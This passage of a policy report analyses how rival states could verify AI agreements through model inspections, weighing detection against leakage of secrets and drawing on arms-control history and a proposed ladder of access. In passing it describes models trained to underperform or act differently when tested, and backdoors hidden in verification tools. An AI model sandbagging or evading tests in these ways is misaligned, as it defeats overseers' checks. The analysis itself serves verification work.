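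The trailing state would slightly prefer white-box tests, because its leakage rises less steeply as tests go deeper. The United States might therefore prefer eight grey-box tests for every ten of its models, and China five white-box tests for every ten of its own. Each schedule would deter cheating equally well and keep its host's leakage to a minimum, though the terms would look unequal.

The host's expected leakage is g/(g + p) multiplied by the leakage per test and divided by d. The best access level for the host is therefore the one with the lowest ratio of leakage per test to d, as long as d is high enough to deter cheating. For the leading state, this ratio is about 3.3 (1/0.3) for black-box access, 10 for grey-box and 15 for white-box, but black-box access can deter cheating only if g/(g + p) is 0.3 or less. Raising the penalty from 6 to 10 would lower g/(g + p) to 0.29. The inspector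 could then deter cheating by testing about 95% of models with black-box access, and the leading state's expected leakage would fall from 4 to about 1.

A strong penalty can therefore replace deep access. This could matter a good deal to the United States and China, because neither government is known to have more than black-box access to its own developers' closed models.

The formula also shows whether a quota of tests is large enough. If a leading state has 12 models and the inspector tests four at random, q is one third, which is too low even with white-box access. The inspector would need to test six models with white-box access or ten with grey-box access.

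#### Repeating a shallow test

An inspector could instead run several black-box tests on the same model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar example in which an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and finds 80% of the faults in those 8. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding a given fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three. By the same reasoning, two black-box tests would detect 1 − 0.7² = 51% of breaches, slightly more than one grey-box test, and would have a leakage of 2 instead of 5.

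This works only if the tests fail independently. If a developer has trained its model to refuse or underperform whenever a question resembles a test, or if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, the second round will probably miss whatever the first one missed. If the two tests use different methods, such as questioning and fine-tuning, each is more likely to catch what the other misses.

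### When nobody knows how good the tests are

No one has measured d for tests between hostile states, and the host has a strong reason to reduce it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. If that cut the detection rate of grey-box tests from 50% to 35%, the host would gain 0.5 on average by cheating even if the inspector tested every model. White-box tests would still deter cheating if their detection rate halved to 40%, provided the inspector used them every time. An inspector that doubts its tests therefore has a reason to ask for deeper access than the table suggests. This makes agreement harder, because the host would suffer the leakage whether or not those doubts were justified.

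Tests can also accuse a host that has complied. In the sandbagging contest that Taylor and colleagues ran, the evaluators first accused all three harmless models. If a test of a harmless model gives a false alarm with probability a, and the host suffers the full penalty for it, compliance no longer pays zero but −qap. The condition becomes

q × [d(g + p) − ap] ≥ g.

If a is 10%, the inspector has to make grey-box tests 91% of the time instead of 80%. If a is 20%, it would have to make them 105% of the time, which is impossible, so grey-box tests no longer deter cheating. White-box tests still deter it if the inspector makes them 59% of the time. Honest hosts would also face penalties fairly often, which might end the agreement before anyone cheated.

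Avenhaus shows that false alarms create another difficulty. Because they harm both sides, an inspector who was sure the host was complying would rather not test at all, which would tempt the host to cheat. Here too, the inspector can get the host to comply by announcing its testing rule in advance. For AI models, the two states could agree to follow any alarm with a second test by another method and to impose a penalty only if that test confirms the finding.

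### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections themselves are the main obstacle to arms control, because monitoring good enough to detect cheating can also reveal how to defeat the inspected state. In their model, one state may arm in secret, and the other may respond with war or by arming itself. Both would be better off with a deal. A deal has to meet two requirements:

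- Monitoring must be good enough to make secret arming unattractive.
- Monitoring must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

The first sets a minimum level of openness and the second a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, the two states can't reach a deal. If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, they could always find one, however tempting it was to cheat. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

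Their evidence comes from three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress without inspections. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because inspectors would have seen how few supplies it had, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

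During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on certain weapons failed in 1964, but the later SALT I talks on similar limits succeeded. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites, which let each side count the other's weapons without permission. The INF Treaty of 1987 still required inspectors, but negotiators had found procedures that revealed little beyond whether each side was complying.

Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in these three periods made up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. The estimate doesn't show that the need for secrecy prevented agreement in each case. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases partly for variety, and other scholars put more weight on domestic politics or on each side's wish to stay ahead. Still, officials in all three periods worried about what inspectors would learn.

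#### Applying the argument to AI

The trade-off should be severe when the banned thing is small, resembles civilian products or is close to other secrets. All three are true of AI models, and the ability inspectors would test is often one of those secrets.

For a leading state, the main danger is that the trailing state will use what it has learned to catch up and then leave the agreement. Suppose the leading state values an agreement at 5. It would then accept grey-box tests, which have an expected leakage of 4, but not white-box tests. If grey-box tests detected only 40% of breaches instead of 50%, the inspector would have to test every model, and the leading state's expected loss from leakage would rise to 5, cancelling out the agreement's value. If they detected any less, no level of access would be acceptable to both states.

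The trailing state's position is more like Britain's in the 1930s, because inspectors might find that its best unreleased model is weaker than outsiders think or that its safeguards are poor. The state could then lose influence with allies and customers, as well as bargaining power with its rival.

Open weights, much like satellites, reduce the need for inspections, but they mostly help the United States because the leading American models are closed. Limits on released Chinese models would need few inspections, so an agreement limited to what each side can check for itself would cover more of China's program than of America's.

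A neutral inspector that reports only whether a state has complied would avoid the trade-off in principle. The United Nations tried something similar in Iraq in the 1990s, but the CIA penetrated the inspection teams. Chinese officials who suspect that inspections are a cover for spying can point to this case.

### What a refusal reveals

Refusing an inspection can look like an admission of guilt. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom formalized this intuition in separate papers in 1981. If sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost, the seller of the best goods will do so. Buyers then assume that the silent sellers are worse than average, so the second-best seller discloses too, and so on until only the worst has anything to gain from silence.

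The same process can apply to model inspections. Suppose there are four equally likely kinds of host, whose models succeed in 0%, 20%, 40% or 60% of simulated attacks on a power grid. If no host admits inspectors, a rival assumes the average success rate, 30%. The host at 0% therefore admits them, which raises the average for the others to 40%. The host at 20% then does the same, which raises the average to 50%. Once the host at 40% follows, the rival can infer that any host still refusing has the most dangerous model.

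The argument assumes that a host loses nothing by being open. Suppose that a host loses 1.5, for example through sanctions, for each 20 percentage points of suspected success. A harmless host that refuses inspection then loses 2.25 if all the others refuse too, and at most 4.5, if its rival assumes the worst. In the earlier example, the trailing state lost 2 through leakage from a grey-box test, and the leading state lost 5. A harmless trailing state would therefore admit inspectors, but a harmless leading state would refuse, so its rival could infer very little from the refusal.

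Iraq shows how much harm can follow from misreading a state's reasons for resisting inspection. After the Gulf War of 1991, its government obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of its Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding weapons programs and protecting Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, so inspectors could hardly investigate one activity without learning about the other. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but American officials took the obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, this misreading contributed to the invasion of 2003.

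American officials would probably be wrong to conclude that a Chinese developer is hiding a dangerous model just because it refuses white-box access. Chinese officials should be at least as careful about an American refusal. A rival can learn more by proposing a test that reveals less, such as one in which only a pass or fail result leaves the host's computers. If the host refuses even that, the need to protect its secrets becomes a less convincing explanation for the refusal.

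### Models of AI agreements

Some recent work applies inspection games to AI within one country. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), for example, models a regulator that checks whether a company has made its AI model forget data it had to delete. The company weighs the fine against the performance it would lose by complying. But a regulator can demand information and collect fines, which a rival state usually can't do.

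*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) directly models two states, a leader and a follower six months behind, that agree to pause the development of more capable models, though either may secretly continue. In the main example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each state, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1. A state that gets caught ends up in the race. In the terms used above, g is 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 and p is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the chance of detection has to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, to deter cheating.

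Such a low figure is encouraging for deterrence, but a state that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of success. A government that considers this too risky would need much closer monitoring.

Detection also has to come in time for the other side to respond. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After 24 months it would need only 5.7, because both states' computing power keeps growing while their models stand still. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive, and in Gan's example it costs more than it is worth after 18.9 months. The agreement could continue through month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but the two states would never start it if monitoring cost twice as much.

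Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it reveals. If the leaked secrets were as great a loss as those resources, the total loss would double, and by Gan's own figures there would be no agreement. This result shouldn't be taken literally, because the figures are illustrative, not estimates. But it suggests that a model of AI inspections that leaves out leakage may be far too optimistic.

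Gan's results also suggest that cheating is harder to deter when rivals are closer to equal. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, though still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A narrower gap in computing power may make equal access fairer, but it leaves less time to respond to cheating, so agreement isn't necessarily easier between equals.

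*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) likewise judges an agreement by how much cheating first would improve a state's chance of winning the race. If monitoring worked almost in real time, a cheater might have only hours to gain a decisive advantage. Occasional tests of finished models can't give warning that quickly, so they would work better alongside continuous checks on computing power.

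*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more optimistic about verification. It argues that a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous for everyone, including the winner, that a state would have little reason to cheat if it trusted its rival to comply. Verification could then work even if it were far from perfect. If g in the invented example were 1 instead of 4, the inspector could deter cheating by running black-box tests on about half the host's models. The paper's argument is plausible for systems that their makers might lose control of, but much weaker for a model that is merely good at cyberattacks, which a state could use without endangering itself.

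#### Uncertain penalties

All these calculations assume that a state caught cheating will suffer for it. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, distinguished several possible consequences, including the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political response, and military measures to restore the balance or go further. None of them is automatic. If the host in the invented example thinks it has only an even chance of being punished, the expected penalty falls from 6 to 3, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 40% to 57%. Grey-box tests can no longer provide that chance, so the inspector has to use white-box tests 71% of the time, which raises the leading state's expected leakage to 8.6.

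The injured state may also hesitate to carry out its threat. In Gan's model, the punishment for cheating is a return to the race. Under one set of assumptions, including an 80% chance that a race ends in catastrophe, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race. The threat becomes believable only after about six months, when safety research has made a race less dangerous. A smaller punishment that the state would actually carry out, such as trade restrictions, might therefore deter cheating better.

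#### More than two players

Developers would be players too, alongside the United States and China. A developer might break the rule without its government's knowledge, and then the developer would gain while the government suffered the penalty. Inspections would deter the developer only if the government passed the penalty on to it.

Other countries may want to send inspectors too. Suppose three states each make independent grey-box tests of a leading state's models and share what they find. Each would need to test about 31% of the models for the three together to reach the required 40% chance of detection, but the total expected leakage would be 4.7, compared with 4 for a single inspecting state, and three governments would have the leading state's secrets. One joint team would leak less if all three trusted it. A country outside the agreement would be harder to deal with, because it could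 build the banned model without breaking any promise, and the fear of falling behind it would increase both members' temptation to cheat.

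## Raising access step by step

Two rival states could start by granting each other very little access and add more as each sees how the other behaves. They don't have to agree at once on all the access that would deter cheating. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a similar approach to the Cold War in 1962 and called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT.

### Why rivals might start small

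Under GRIT, one state publicly announces a friendly step, takes it without waiting for a deal, and invites its rival to respond. If the rival takes a comparable step, the first state takes a bigger one. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), each step should be small and reversible enough to be safe, but large and clear enough to convince the rival of a real change. Osgood also wanted the steps to vary in kind and to continue for a considerable time even without a response, according to *Clinton St. Quarterly* (1987).

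In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later Khrushchev halted production of strategic bombers. The two governments soon agreed on a hotline, and that summer they signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. By autumn the exchange had stalled, partly because West Germany objected and an American election was approaching. It is unclear how much Osgood influenced Kennedy. The Belfer Center article reports that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had not heard of GRIT until the 1980s.

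The political scientist Robert Axelrod showed in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) how cooperation can last without trust. He described computer tournaments of a repeated game in which each player gains by betraying the other once, but both do better if they keep cooperating. The winning strategy, "tit for tat", was to cooperate first and then copy the other player's last move.

Let c be what a state gains from each honest round of access, b what it gains by betraying its rival once and ending the exchange, and w the chance that each round leads to another. Honesty is worth c + cw + cw² + … = c/(1 − w), so betrayal doesn't pay if

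w ≥ 1 − c/b.

If c is 2 and b is 5, w has to be at least 60%. If deeper access raises b to 15, w has to be at least 87%. Small steps help by keeping b low. But a state that expects the AI race to end soon will have a low w, and may betray its rival even over a small step.

Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, studied what a friendly step reveals about the state that takes it. A promise that puts nothing at risk reveals little, because a hostile state would make it too. In Kydd's model, a state can reassure its rival if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested this model in laboratory experiments and noted that little empirical work existed on how states reassure each other.

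A good step has to reveal something about a state's intentions, do that state little harm if its rival cheats, and be reversible. The first two requirements conflict, because a state that plans to cheat would also be willing to take a step with almost no risk.

Access to an AI model is harder to reverse than a halt to nuclear testing, because inspectors keep what they have learned even after the host stops admitting them. Suppose a host plans five tests, each of which leaks information worth 1 if the inspectors misuse it. If the host has an 80% chance of noticing misuse after each test and then stops, it loses about 1.25 on average instead of 5. But inspectors can take the information home and misuse it there, where the host is less likely to notice. If the chance of noticing is only 20%, the host loses about 3.4, so dividing the access into small steps protects it much less.

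### The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion on the other's soil. They wanted to settle a dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate had not approved the treaty. Both governments said they were complying with it, but American officials repeatedly accused the Soviets of "likely" violations.

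Much of the dispute stemmed from geology. American experts estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves, using a formula based largely on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. An equally large explosion in Kazakhstan produces a stronger signal, so it looks bigger. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) report that American officials corrected for only about half the difference the data suggested.

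The Reagan administration wanted to use a method called CORRTEX instead. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb, and the spreading shock wave crushes the cable. How fast the cable shortens shows how fast the shock wave is moving, and the engineers estimate the yield from that speed. The method needs careful preparation because, for a test near the limit, an error of one meter in the distance to the bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

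According to *Joint Verification Experiment*, specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, and the two sides decided to compare their methods by experiment. In May 1988 they signed terms in Moscow for one explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, with each side allowed to use its own technique at both. The White House said in a statement (Reagan Library, 1988) that the United States hoped to give the Soviets the information they needed to accept routine use of CORRTEX.

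In July the US Air Force loaded 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment for the flight to Semipalatinsk, according to a caption in *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. Leakage was a concern here too. A list of 1988 files in the National Archives includes a memo on "JVE Intrusiveness Issues" and an evaluation of an "anti-intrusion device", presumably because a cable so close to a bomb might pick up more than the bomb's yield.

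The Nevada test took place on August 17, with Soviet scientists present. CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. Soviet seismic instruments, which American officials had called unreliable, measured it at 140, the planned yield. The Soviet news agency TASS reported this. The CORRTEX result was still within its stated error of 30%, and neither government treated it as a violation. Two states testing AI models together for the first time would also benefit from agreeing beforehand not to penalize each other for a surprising result.

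The Semipalatinsk test followed in September. In June 1990 the two presidents signed new protocols that allowed on-site measurement of tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September. The treaty took effect in December, but the Soviet Union had held its last test in October, so the Americans never used their new rights on a Soviet explosion.

The experiment may have mattered more for the relationships it built than for its technical findings. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, considered the contact with American physicists its main result. The Soviet scientist Evgeny Avrorin credited a step-by-step process with building trust.

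A comparable AI experiment would be harder to interpret than a measurement of nuclear yield, which is a single physical quantity. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements and objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent yet.

### An illustrative ladder

The following ladder is an illustration, not something either government has proposed. Each rung assumes that the lower ones are working.

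| Rung | Entry condition | Leading state's main risk | Trailing state's main risk | What would halt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident notices | A shared definition of an incident and a responsible office on each side | Revealing a flaw before fixing it | The same, and new arguments for export controls | Proof that a state hid a serious incident |
| 2. Shared test methods | A few prompt and accurate notices | Teaching its rival how to build or hide an ability | Revealing gaps in its testing | Signs that a state is training models to pass the tests |
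| 3. Both sides test the same open-weight model | Methods clear enough for the other side to repeat | Revealing how good its testers are | The same, and bad publicity if the model is its own | A state withholds its results |
| 4. Black-box tests of released closed models | Similar results on rung 3, limits on queries, and developers' consent | Distillation and ways around safeguards | Exposure of weak safeguards | Queries outside the agreed plan |
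| 5. Black-box tests before release | A year on rung 4 without a known leak | Revealing its lead and launch plans | Revealing that its next model is weak | A leaked test result, or a release without the promised test |
| 6. Deeper access on hardware that neither side controls alone | Both sides' engineers have tried to break into the hardware and failed | Theft of the weights | Theft of the weights, and exposure of its training methods | Any sign of tampering |

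The two governments have announced plans for an incident channel but have not said what would count as an incident. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) reported that experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity. The channel should probably stay open even if the states halt all higher steps of access, since they would need it most in a crisis.

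The third rung is the closest to the 1988 experiment. It could also measure how often inspectors' tests detect a hidden ability, which inspectors badly need to know. Each side could take copies of an open-weight model, hide a harmless ability in some of them, and challenge the other to find it. If a team found the ability in 10 of 20 altered models, its true detection rate would probably be between 27% and 73%. If it found 50 of 100, the range would narrow to 40–60%. The measured rates would be somewhat too high, because each state would save its best concealment methods for real use.

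The first three rungs don't require a developer to open a closed model, but they also can't show whether a closed model breaks an agreement. In the hypothetical inspection game earlier in this report, even black-box tests were too weak to deter cheating. Two states could use the first five rungs to gain experience, but a ban on dangerous models might have to wait until they reach the sixth.

### Unequal rungs

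The two states can be on different rungs. For example, if China allowed early tests of its open-weight models in exchange for later tests of closed American ones, China would be on rung 5 and the United States on rung 4. If the United States granted access, China could also respond by cracking down on unauthorized distillation, which would follow Osgood's rule that steps should vary in kind.

China's open-weight releases are little evidence of friendly intentions in Beijing, because Chinese developers have commercial reasons to publish. A promise to let American testers examine each major model two weeks before publication would be a clearer signal.

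Another of Osgood's rules, to keep making concessions even if the rival doesn't respond, suits AI less well. A leading state could keep sending incident notices for a long time without a response, but it would be unwise to keep giving a rival access to its closed models without getting anything back, because each test could reveal something that can't be made secret again.

A leading state is safer if each step is worthwhile by itself. In the earlier example, equal grey-box access leaves the leading state worse off by 1 and the trailing state better off by 6. If the trailing state promises to pay 3 afterwards, the leading state should accept only if the chance of payment is more than one in three. It would do better to insist on payment when it grants access.

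### What researchers have proposed

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) would stay near the bottom of such a ladder. Sheehan, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wants each country to make its own AI safer while sharing some information about threats and testing methods. Sheehan thinks even an adversary should probably have a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. Sheehan would treat binding agreements as a bonus and opposes loosening chip controls on China in return for safety work.

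Sheehan's ratio is a sensible way to think about rung 2, but it is hard to apply because nobody has a common scale for safety and capability. Sheehan also accepts that testing for a new ability can be close to working out how to build it. In such cases the two sides could discuss only their general approach.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared four areas of cooperation by the risk that joint work would advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or allow sabotage. They judged research on verification and shared protocols easier than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations, which supports putting methods on a lower step than tests of closed models. Even in verification research, a state could hide a backdoor in a jointly built tool and later use it to fake compliance.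 Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the two states tell each other where their major AI data centers are and how capable their internal models are. These disclosures could fit between the first two rungs, though a report on internal models might reveal more than a black-box test of a model on sale.

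#### Replacing technology with physical access

The highest level of access depends on hardware that doesn't fully exist yet. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace immature technology. For example, states could send inspectors to count chips now instead of waiting for tamper-proof chips that report their own location. But this replaces a technical problem with a political one, since each state would have to let its rival's inspectors into its data centers.

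*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of verification.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of its work | States may not trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Devices approved by both sides check data passing between chips | Needs new devices |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar signals show whether the declared work accounts for all activity | Unsolved technical problems |
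| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many staff know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and intercepts | Others can't easily check the findings |

The last three need little new technology, but a determined state could probably get around the first three until engineers have done much more work. The paper also proposes "trusted clusters", small groups of chips that both sides can physically secure. These would suit grey-box or white-box tests because neither state could secretly change the equipment.

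The United States could test some of this technology alone. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export enforcement as a trial for broader agreements. One method estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to respond to trusted servers.

#### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go much further. Their draft treaty would:

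- ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what they estimate DeepSeek used for its R1 model
- require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² calculations
- move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s into monitored facilities
- allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours
- require 12 months' notice of withdrawal.

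A challenge inspection would need the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. Each could therefore block an inspection of itself, which seems a serious weakness in a treaty meant for states that don't trust each other.

Scher and colleagues also describe a hypothetical six-stage path. It begins with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. It then adds secure channels, yearly confidential reports on important AI systems, and advance notice of large training runs. Next, the two states would negotiate limits and test ways to monitor chips before the treaty takes effect. The last two stages concern making superintelligence safe and eventually building it. The two states never test each other's models on this path, so it avoids much of the leakage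 discussed here, but the yearly reports would be hard to check.

### How the ladder could fail

The states might never move past the easiest steps. van der Vink and Paine argue that this happened with nuclear testing, where years of debate over how to measure large explosions delayed a complete ban. CORRTEX, one of the measuring methods, could not detect secret tests because engineers had to prepare each site in advance. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some colleagues welcomed this limitation, since time spent on CORRTEX made it easier to resist a ban. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had its own seismic stations in the Soviet Union, so their article is hardly neutral, but the official's account supports it.

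Governments could stall over AI in the same way, holding meetings on test methods for years and citing those meetings as progress. They could reduce this risk by setting a date for trying the next level of access at least once. But *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop verification before technical limits do.

Raising access step by step may be too slow even if it works. In the nuclear case, 33 months passed between the summit that approved the experiment and the Senate's vote. At METR's estimated rate, AI time horizons would double about nine times in that period, so test methods agreed at the start might be obsolete by the end.

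A trailing state could also behave well on the early steps, collect what it can, and leave once it has caught up. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a similar problem with American promises not to use powerful AI against other countries. If the eventual gain is large enough, an aggressive state will pretend to be restrained until it can win. Years of good behavior on steps that require little sacrifice therefore prove less than they seem to. Even an honest signal can become out of date, because leaders change their minds or are replaced.

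The leading state could leave early too. It might use rung 5 to learn how good China's next models are, tighten its chip controls in response, and then refuse to go further.

To deter withdrawal, the draft treaty would require a state that leaves to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention a stronger option, in which each state could permanently shut down the other's chips. Either state could then punish a rival that left with its secrets, but each would have to trust the other not to shut down its chips first.
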